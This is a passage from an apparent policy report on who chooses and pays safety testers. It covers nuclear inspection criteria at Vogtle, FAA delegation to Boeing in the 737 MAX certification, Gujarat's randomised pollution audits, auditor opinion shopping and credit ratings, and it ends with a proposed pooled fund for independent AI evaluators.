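*Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, a presentation by Southern Nuclear's ITAAC manager, Roberts, gives the same totals for Unit 3. The company told the NRC that the number of notices had become an administrative burden. The NRC had expected a merged notice to take as long to review as all its parts together, but it took about as long as a much smaller notice had before. Nist and Lopez-Santiago attribute this to early reviews of the company's plans for each test. The review times alone cannot rule out that reviewers also looked less closely at each part.

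The amendment process made changes visible but not especially hard to get. The NRC almost always finished by the date the company had requested, and its managers tracked speed as a measure of performance. Outsiders had limited means of resisting. Before fuel loading, anyone whose interests the plant may affect can request a hearing, but under section 52.103 they must first show that the plant has not met or will not meet a criterion, and that the failure would endanger adequate protection of the public. Anyone who thinks the criterion itself was too lenient must file a separate petition to change the licence, which does not stop the plant from loading fuel unless the NRC issues an order with immediate effect.

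### Wrong, vague and impossible criteria

One Vogtle criterion was impossible to meet. It required inspecting the protective sheaths on certain temperature sensors in their final, "as built" position, but workers could install the sensors only after loading the fuel, and the owner could not load fuel until it had met every criterion. Southern Nuclear asked for a change in October 2021, and the NRC (2021) approved it, noting that checks after fuel loading would cover what the revised requirement left out.

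Other criteria were too specific. The accumulator test called for nitrogen, but the plant's nitrogen system was not ready when Southern Nuclear wanted to run a test. Compressed air would have worked just as well, but the company had to file for an amendment and an exemption. Unit 4's row still specified nitrogen in 2022, and the company used nitrogen. Another set of rows required piping and components to meet a whole section of an engineering code, although the NRC cared mainly about whether they would hold pressure, so harmless weld spatter counted as a departure from a licence requirement. Staff eventually created a category of minor findings to spend less time on such defects, which gave the regulator back some of the discretion the fixed wording had removed.

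Vague wording led to disputes between Southern Nuclear and the NRC. Several rows called for tests under "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow, but the licence never defined these with numbers. For one set of valves, testing at full operating conditions would have discharged part of the reactor's cooling system into the containment building. Southern Nuclear also read a row on access control as requiring only an inspection of the barriers that keep intruders out, while the NRC thought the company also had to show that the barriers worked. The company eventually did the extra testing, but its first reading shows how a fixed criterion can encourage an owner to do only what the wording requires.

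The NRC also published the list of rows it had targeted for inspection, so Southern Nuclear could see which work would get the closest look. There is no evidence in the record that the company took less care elsewhere, and inspectors also examined its general quality controls and compared a sample of notices with the files behind them. Nist and Lopez-Santiago recommend dropping preselected targets because inspectors lost time trying to inspect particular rows whenever the construction schedule slipped. A more flexible sample would also be harder for a company to predict.

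Some changes came late enough to raise the question of whether the standard was being adjusted to fit the building. In January 2021, almost nine years into the licence, the NRC amended the required gap at one wall of Unit 3's auxiliary building, according to NRC's *Unit 3 Auxiliary Building Wall 11 Seismic Gap Requirements* (2021). Such gaps keep neighbouring structures from striking each other in an earthquake. A late change may be safe if the original figure was too cautious, but by then the owner has a strong financial interest in the outcome. The open procedure at least requires the NRC to defend the new figure as safe.

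Fixed criteria also depend on knowing the product well. Engineers could set limits on the accumulators' resistance because they had already calculated how the cooling system should behave in an accident. The AP1000 design was certified before Vogtle's licence, and NRC staff spent about seven years observing AP1000 construction and testing in China. Where designers had left details open, as with some piping and the digital control systems, the NRC used "design acceptance criteria", which set out how to complete the design and check the result. These let the NRC issue a licence before the design is complete, but they rely more on the method, and engineers can follow an agreed method and still produce a poor design.

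## Aircraft type certification and the delegation of findings to the maker

The NRC could write Vogtle's criteria in advance because engineers already understood the AP1000. Aviation authorities start from general rules for all large airliners and add new ones only for novel features that those rules do not cover. In the United States, most of the people who then judge whether an airliner meets the rules work for its manufacturer.

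### From the application to the certificate

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, and the law requires the agency to issue one when it finds that the design meets the safety rules. The maker and the FAA first agree on the list of rules that apply, called the certification basis. For a new airliner, these are normally the rules for large aircraft in force when the maker applies, so the maker doesn't have to redesign a half-finished aircraft each time the FAA amends a rule.

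If the rules do not adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it. In 2007 it did so to address the hazards of the lithium batteries in Boeing's 787. Batteries on two aircraft failed in January 2013, and the FAA grounded the type for more than three months. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded that Boeing's assessment had not considered the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell and that the FAA had accepted the assessment without catching the omission.

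The maker next submits certification plans, which list the rules each system must meet and say whether the maker will show compliance by analysis, ground tests or flight tests. For complex systems, the maker also proposes a rating for how severe the effects of a failure would be. The FAA's guidance ties each rating to a tolerable frequency of about once in 100,000 flight hours for a "major" failure, once in ten million for a "hazardous" one and once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. The failure of a single part also must not cause a catastrophic failure. The rating therefore determines how many backups a system needs.

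The applicant has to show that the aircraft complies with the regulations, and the FAA has to make a formal finding that it does. The maker's pilots fly the aircraft first. Once the FAA is satisfied that the prototype matches the design and is safe to test, it authorises official flight tests, in which its own pilots take part. It issues the type certificate when it has made all the findings.

In 2012, Boeing asked the FAA to certify the 737 MAX by amending the 737's certificate, which dates from 1967, rather than by issuing a new one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the MAX's certification basis combined rules from 1967 and 2012 with several from the years between. A maker can follow an older rule for parts that the change does not affect, or where the latest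 rule would be impractical or add little safety.

Boeing used the impracticality exception to avoid installing a modern crew-alerting system, which tells pilots which of several warnings to deal with first. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes a 2013 presentation in which Boeing asked finance staff for help with "how to structure our cost story". The FAA accepted Boeing's argument. Some experts think such a system would have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two MAX crashes.

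An advisory committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation concluded that a new certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX would not have made the scrutiny more rigorous or the aircraft safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect". The joint review found that the FAA had followed its rule on changed designs, which worked for separate changes but did not account for their combined effect or how pilots would cope with them. This criticism is more useful, because a new certificate would have applied newer rules without necessarily requiring anyone to examine the aircraft as a whole.

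### Boeing's employees as the FAA's representatives

Section 44702(d) of title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the head of the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate to "a qualified private person" or that person's employees. The agency may also delegate the issuing of certificates, and it may withdraw a delegation at any time. The FAA explains on its website that it delegates because it lacks the resources to keep up with a growing industry by itself.

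For decades, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it, many of them company employees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gives the authority to a company, which runs a unit of staff who act for the FAA. When the 737 MAX was being certified, Boeing chose these staff, called authorised representatives, with little FAA involvement. They could approve test results, technical reports and whole certification plans. Others in the unit could inspect finished aircraft and issue the airworthiness certificate that each one needs before delivery. The FAA kept the authority to issue the type certificate and to make any finding it chose to retain.

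The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work so its own engineers could concentrate on new and safety-critical designs. That is a sensible use of scarce specialists, and a company engineer who has spent twenty years on hydraulic systems probably knows them better than an official who covers several aircraft. U.S. airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when delegation was already extensive, but this is weak evidence about how well the system handled a new design, because the record mostly reflects older aircraft and better training, maintenance and air traffic control.

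Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. The FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, six of them senior, so there were more than 60 representatives per engineer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work.

Like embedded evaluators in AI companies, the representatives saw the product from the inside, but Boeing paid and supervised them. Boeing managers and advisers also stood between them and the FAA, so the agency's engineers received fewer enquiries but also less information. Representatives could contact the FAA to clarify a technical method, but they were not required to report concerns. A former Boeing safety engineer told the *Seattle Times* that designees under the earlier system had expected to lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would, and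 that this check was gone.

### A flight control system that changed after its assessment

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sat differently on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It read one of two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

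MCAS originally worked only at high speed, in manoeuvres that are rare in airline flight, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On March 30, two senior managers approved a new version that worked at low speed, could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, and could activate repeatedly. The version on a Boeing military tanker used two sensors and activated only once, and the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

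In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew of the test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed, with an authorised representative's concurrence, to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

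In December 2015 a representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following June, after a test pilot had struggled against repeated activations, the same representative recommended a closer look. Boeing adjusted the software slightly and concluded that there was "no real requirement violation" and that a faulty sensor did not call for a redesign, because pilots could handle the problem with familiar techniques. Nobody took these concerns to the FAA, so although the representatives had identified the main hazards, their warnings reached only Boeing, which would have had to pay for the changes.

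Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA about the expanded system on numerous occasions and that FAA staff had watched it work in flight tests. This is partly true, since some people at the FAA did know:

| FAA office | Its role | What it knew about the redesign before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilots in the Seattle certification office | Flew the MAX to check its handling | Knew, because the redesign affected their tests, but did not tell other offices |
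| Office supervising Boeing's representatives | Approved plans and handled retained findings | Did not know, because Boeing did not update the plans or notify it |
| Group responsible for pilot training | Reviewed training and the flight manual | Did not know, and agreed to remove MCAS from the manual |

Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked for that removal about three hours after the managers approved the stronger system. The committee could not establish whether he knew of the approval.

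The FAA had at first kept the most relevant findings. In April 2015 it retained approval of the stabiliser's safety analysis. Boeing submitted a revised version in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a second analysis, of the automatic flight controls, because it needed corrections. At the same time, it let Boeing approve the final edits. The FAA certified the MAX on March 8.

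Even if the FAA had kept both analyses, it might have missed the danger. The joint review found that Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. After the first crash, FAA staff concluded that an independent reader could not have understood the whole system from the safety assessment alone. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers (formal records of unusual technical questions) on the MAX, but none on MCAS. However, the joint review thought that FAA engineers would probably have demanded one if they had known all the details. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

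Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down.

Between the crashes, the FAA had better information and still let the MAX fly. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for stopping unwanted stabiliser movement, but removed the reference to MCAS from the draft order. An FAA risk analysis the next month estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency was waiting for Boeing's software update when the second aircraft crashed. A draft review by FAA staff had also found gaps in what Boeing had told them, but no breach of the regulations.

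In 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. This is more troubling than a broken rule would have been. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded more generally that meeting every applicable rule does not guarantee safety when complex systems interact in unforeseen ways.

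FAA managers also overruled their own engineers. The House committee described two cases in which agency specialists thought a Boeing design did not meet the rules and managers sided with the company, one over the MAX's rudder cable and the other over the 787's lightning protection. When the FAA surveyed its safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service said outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff surveyed responded, so the true share could be well above or below that.

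The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's harshest judgments, such as the charge that Boeing had a "culture of concealment", deserve some caution. But its account of the redesign rests largely on Boeing's own emails and agrees with the joint review and the inspector general on the main facts.

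### What 96% and 39% measured

Accounts of the MAX often claim that the FAA delegated 96% of the certification work to Boeing. *The New York Times* published that figure in July 2019 and attributed it to an agency official. It described how much of its own work the company was certifying by 2018, a year after the FAA had approved the first MAX. Other figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
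|---|---|---|
| 96% | Boeing's certification work in 2018, on all its aircraft | An agency official, through *The New York Times* |
| 94% | Certification activities that four American makers approved for their own aircraft in 2018 | FAA data, through the inspector general |
| 32% | MAX certification plans delegated in 2013 (28 of 87) | The inspector general |
| 87% | MAX certification plans delegated by November 2016 (79 of 91) | The inspector general |

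The joint review put the initial share of MAX plans delegated at about 40%, perhaps because it counted them differently. The last two rows are the most relevant to the crashes, and the rise between them is more informative than either number, because the FAA gave up most of its retained plans while the aircraft was still changing. All the figures give a plan for cabin fittings the same weight as one for flight controls, so an authority could safely delegate even 95% of its findings if it kept the most important ones.

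The 39% comes from an internal Boeing survey of November 2016, which a whistleblower gave to the House committee. More than 520 members of Boeing's ODA unit took part, and 39% of them, or about 200 people, said they perceived undue pressure. Four-fifths of those had encountered it more than once. Of all respondents, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In their comments, participants mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of working for Boeing and the FAA at once.

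The survey found that 39% of respondents had felt pressure, not that they had approved something they thought unsafe. Only about a third of the representatives answered, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. Even if none of the others had felt any, the share would be about 13% of the whole unit. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out to Congress that 97% of respondents understood how to report pressure, but knowing how does little good when many were afraid to do it.

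### What Congress changed and what the FAA gave back

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. From 2022, the FAA had to approve each new member of a company's ODA unit. The law let unit members speak directly to FAA staff and made it illegal for supervisors at airliner makers to interfere with them. It also requires makers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can manoeuvre an aircraft without the pilot's input. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react, a rule that addresses the ten-second test that nobody sent to the agency.

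The act also barred the FAA, after two years, from approving any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Two more MAX models were still awaiting approval when the deadline came in December 2022, and Congress lifted it for them. In return, it required Boeing to add safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet, including another source of angle-of-attack data. The licensee at Vogtle also asked for changes to its criteria late in the project, but it had to apply to the regulator, whereas Boeing could lobby Congress.

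The first reviews of the reforms were mixed. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported the inspector general's view that much work remained. An expert panel required by the act published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but the panel thought they could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who loses work in a downturn.

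The FAA had already taken back part of Boeing's authority. In 2019 it stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. From September 29, 2025, it let Boeing issue certificates for both types again, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the others.

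By the start of 2026, Boeing had recovered about half of one delegated power, issuing airworthiness certificates. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, so issuing them would not have exposed the flaw in MCAS, which was part of the design. But alternating weeks is a clever way to restore trust gradually, because the FAA can compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's staff on the same production lines. If Boeing's staff consistently find fewer defects, the agency will have reason to ask why.

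### Europe's second judgment

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also relies on company engineers, but they do not act for the agency. A large European maker such as Airbus must hold a design organisation approval, which requires an independent check of every demonstration that a design meets the rules. Compliance verification engineers who work for the maker carry out this check, and they may not verify documents they wrote themselves. EASA decides how closely to involve itself in each part of a project based on that part's novelty and risk.

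The arrangement resembles the NRC's rule that a reactor's designers and checkers may share an employer. It is clearer than the American system because a verification engineer's signature is the company's own statement, and nobody can mistake it for the authority's finding. But the engineers still depend on the maker for their pay and careers, so they may face the same pressures as Boeing's representatives. Protection has to come from what EASA chooses to check itself.

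EASA also provides a second opinion on American aircraft. Under a bilateral agreement, the FAA and EASA rely heavily on each other's work, and EASA had accepted the MAX in 2017 after a limited review of its own. It grounded the aircraft on March 12, 2019, a day before the FAA did. Weeks later, EASA told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself and conduct a broader review of the flight controls.

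EASA's pilots flew the modified MAX in Canada in September 2020. The FAA cleared the aircraft to return to service on November 18, and EASA did so on January 27, 2021. EASA agreed with the FAA on the main repairs, including the use of both sensors. Unlike the FAA, it let crews disable a false stall warning that shakes the control column, and it temporarily barred some high-precision landings on autopilot. Boeing also agreed to develop a third, calculated source of the angle reading.

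An independent test was valuable because the American one had come under suspicion. In December 2020, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. EASA's review kept airlines' aircraft idle for a few more weeks. It was possible only because EASA had its own engineers and test pilots and controlled access to a market Boeing could not do without.

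### Recommendations that need an answer

The NTSB investigates accidents, determines their probable causes and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. It does not certify aircraft and has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA without reviewing its own decisions.

Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond formally in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the NTSB sends. The response must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, adopt part of it or refuse. It must also include a timetable for full or partial adoption, or reasons for a refusal. The recommendations and responses are public, and the NTSB rates each response as acceptable or unacceptable. In practice the FAA answers the recommendations on aviation safety.

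This duty goes further than the 90-day rule on FDA committees, which requires a decision but no reply to the panel's arguments. But the duty does not cover private companies, so a manufacturer can leave a recommendation unanswered.

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA based on its work on the two MAX crashes. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and respond correctly, without testing how they would react to several alarms at once. The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess such assumptions on the MAX and to ensure that other airliner makers did the same. The recommendations therefore covered the standard for judging safety assessments as well as the faulty aircraft. A reviewer working only on the MAX might not have questioned that standard.

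A regulator that must reply to safety recommendations can still leave a danger in place for years. In 1996, a fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA flight 800 and killed 230 people. That December, the NTSB recommended that the FAA look at ways to keep explosive vapour out of tanks, such as filling the empty space with nitrogen. Industry advisers told the FAA that nitrogen systems would cost too much, and the agency did not require airlines to reduce the danger until July 2008. Meanwhile, the NTSB kept the recommendation open and publicly listed it among its most wanted improvements, and FAA researchers developed a simpler and cheaper system.

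## Who chooses and pays the tester

The NTSB can criticise Boeing without losing income, because Congress funds it. Most outside testers have less protection. An accounting firm that gives a client a qualified opinion may lose next year's audit, and a company that expects a harsh opinion from one firm can look for a more lenient one. A tester that takes no fee may still depend on the company for access. An AI developer that disliked an evaluator's last report can offer less data or time for the next, or not invite the evaluator back. The FAA's representatives at Boeing were on the company's payroll, but a separate firm that needs the contract can face much the same pressure.

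### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, took readings of its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose and paid the auditor. As safeguards, an auditor could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the board could decertify one that filed false reports.

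Before the experiment, auditors and plants said that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. An honest audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the board, on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly put about half the plants under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the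 auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges rechecked a sample of those plants as well, without warning the auditors. The hired auditors had reported 7% of readings for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys) above the legal limit, while the rechecks found 59% above it.

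| | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of passes in audits over passes in rechecks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The last row shows the main result, a fall of about 80% in false reports of compliance. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant assigned to it than at one that had hired it. The fall therefore did not come from better firms joining the scheme. Assigned auditors still reported far too many particulate readings just under the limit, so some false reporting continued.

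About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28%. The 0.21 estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants and drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

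The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made the cuts and many of them stayed over the limit. The board's penalties explain this, since honest reports changed behaviour where the board was known to act on them. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 50% above the limit.

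### How far the result travels

Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because a plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and with rechecks alone auditors could still profit from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but every assigned auditor became eligible at the same time, so there was no randomized comparison. The two-year study also could not show whether the colleges would eventually start colluding with the auditors.

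Pollution is also unusually easy to recheck. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later and compare the result with the regulatory limit. An auditor's doubt that a company will survive the year can't be checked this way. Financial auditors also need a long time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that random assignments there might have to last longer than a year. They believe that the conflict of interest exists in every market of this kind. The experiment supports that view, but the 80% figure comes from small and medium-sized plants in two Indian cities.

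Gujarat adopted only part of the package. From 2015 the board's software assigned auditors at random and plants paid a set fee, but the on-site rechecks had not started by 2019. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funded the study, reports this delay. One former official said the board had adopted only the practical suggestions. Without rechecks, the scheme in use may not perform as well as the one in the experiment. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but kept their old rules.

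India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 use some of the design. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a randomised process will assign projects to auditors, who may not audit anyone they have advised. But according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), industries can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. At the end of 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to run the scheme.

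### Shopping for an audit opinion

Researchers can't recheck an audit opinion by measurement, so they have to infer whether companies change auditors to get a better one. Companies tend to switch after a bad opinion. Early studies often found that the new auditor's opinion was no more favorable, and some researchers concluded that shopping for opinions did not work. But a company in trouble may get a bad opinion from any auditor, so a better test compares the new opinion with the one the old auditor would have given.

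Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, estimated how often American companies that dismissed their auditors between 1996 and 1998 did so to get a more favourable opinion. He used a statistical model to predict each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion from its existing auditor and from a new one. Companies were more likely to dismiss the existing auditor when it was the more likely of the two to give an unfavourable opinion, and Lennox attributes 17% of dismissals to opinion shopping. Those dismissals also came later in the reporting period, when a company has a better idea of what its auditor will say. The 17% is still an inference about motive, and it could include companies that left a stricter auditor because it was also more expensive.

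Evidence from other countries suggests that the form of opinion shopping depends on the market. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain obtained more favorable audit opinions by changing audit firms, but found no sign that they did so by changing the partner in charge. An earlier Chinese study had found that companies shopped among partners.

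### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. Investors paid for the grades until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies and banks whose bonds they graded. By the 2000s a bank could bundle risky mortgages into securities, ask several agencies how they would grade them, and hire whichever was most generous. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top grade in 2006.

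Whether payment by issuers caused this is disputed. The agencies' models assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, an error that many investors with their own money at stake also made. Issuers had also paid for corporate bond ratings for three decades without a comparable collapse. The economist Lawrence White argues that this is because thousands of companies issue bonds, so no single one matters much to an agency, whereas a handful of banks brought most of the mortgage deals and could take large fees elsewhere.

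Several comparisons support the view that fees influenced ratings. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Standard & Poor's gave lower grades to the same bonds. The gap closed after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974. Duflo and colleagues cite two later studies. One compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their grades differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. The other found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. A bad model probably explains much of the scale of the losses, but it cannot easily explain why grades varied with the fees.

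### Rules that leave the client paying

Lawmakers have mostly let clients keep paying their auditors while trying to limit the influence this gives them. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved the choice of auditor from managers to the audit committee, whose members may not hold other paid roles in the company. This helps when managers are hiding something, but the committee's members are still directors of the company. At Super Micro, the auditor stopped trusting the committee as well as the managers.

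The act also bans auditors from selling their clients certain other services. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for other work. The ban removes an obvious temptation, but the evidence that such work had damaged audits is mixed. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) found no significant link between corrected accounts and the fees paid to auditors for financial systems design or internal audit, two of the services Congress had banned. The audit fee alone may make auditors dependent on their clients.

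Rotation limits how long a tester and a client can keep up a comfortable relationship. American rules require the lead audit partner to change after five years, while the European Union generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten, with extensions. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified for mandatory firm rotation before the 2002 act, but Congress did not adopt it. Italy has required changes of firm since the 1970s, and Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of reported earnings there was lower in the first three years after a change, presumably while the new firm was still learning about the company. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, since an auditor about to lose one plant still wanted other plants to hear that it was lenient.

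A regulator can also order a review and make the firm pay for it, as the NRC did with PG&E over Diablo Canyon. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a report from an independent "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints this person, and the firm pays in both cases. It is safer for the authority to appoint the reviewer, because one appointed by the firm may hope for more work from it. In 2014 PwC paid New York's banking regulator $25 million after removing a warning from a report on Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ at the bank's request. The bank had chosen PwC and gave the report to regulators.

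### Fees that no single company can withhold

Since 1992 American drug makers have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews, and in the 2026 financial year filing an application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million. The maker cannot choose its reviewers, and it pays whether or not the agency approves the drug. This removes the incentive to please an individual applicant, but the industry keeps some collective influence because Congress renews the fees every five years after the FDA negotiates with drug companies, and the terms include target dates for decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data.

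Listed companies and brokers also pay a compulsory fee to fund the PCAOB, which supervises auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The United States came closer to the Gujarat model in 2010, when the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to mortgage-backed and similar securities. The final law replaced the requirement with a study, and the SEC never set up the board.

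### A proposed fund for AI evaluators

Most outside evaluators of frontier models now work at a developer's invitation or for a fee from it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models, along with standard terms that stop companies shopping for auditors and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors. In November 2026, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues set out what a replacement for the current arrangement could look like in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have some stake in a larger role for independent evaluators.

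Under their plan, the law would make AI companies pay into a pooled fund in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation their systems need. An oversight body would license evaluators for particular kinds of work. A separately governed administrator would then run each assignment as follows:

1. Licensed evaluators bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the access they need.
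2. An allocation committee, on which the companies have no vote, rejects bids that fall short on expertise or security and only then compares prices. If several qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
3. The company may object to the chosen evaluator on the ground of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but it may not pick another.
4. The fund pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings are.

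The oversight body would review a mixture of randomly chosen and high-stakes evaluations afterwards and could withdraw a licence. Part of the fund would be set aside for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. These checks play the role that engineering colleges played in Gujarat. However, a committee choosing among bids has more discretion than a lottery and could come to favour the same few firms.

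Kalkar and colleagues do not estimate the cost of their proposal, which would include funding several institutions that do not yet exist or have no mandate for this work, among them the administrator, the oversight body and the organisations that would certify individual evaluators. Proper testing also costs more than a convenient report. In Gujarat, the fee was nearly twice the going rate, and a tentative estimate put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. Frontier developers can afford far larger fees, but if a few companies provide most of a fund's income, its managers may be reluctant to anger any of them. A legal duty to pay would reduce that risk. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over content the company removes, is financed through an irrevocable trust but still depends on Meta for top-ups.

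The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix by law. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more volunteered than the researchers could use. By contrast, Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. If only two or three teams can test a model for dangerous biological skills, random assignment changes little, and strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude all of them. The plan sets money aside for training and new entrants, but this would take years to have much effect.

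The third objection is speed. Leading developers release a model about every two months, according to the paper, and a new round of bids, security checks and disputes over access could take longer than a model stays on the market. An evaluator that has worked with a developer before can start sooner because it knows the systems and has clearance. The fund could keep much of that advantage by assigning an evaluator to a developer for a fixed term of two or three years, covering every release, while another team rechecks a sample of the results. The developer would still not choose the evaluator, and an evaluator that gave one model a poor verdict would still test the next one.

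## How frontier AI evaluation divides testing from decision today

No such fund exists yet. Developers choose most of their own outside evaluators, and their executives decide what to do about the results.

### Who decides under the developers' own rules

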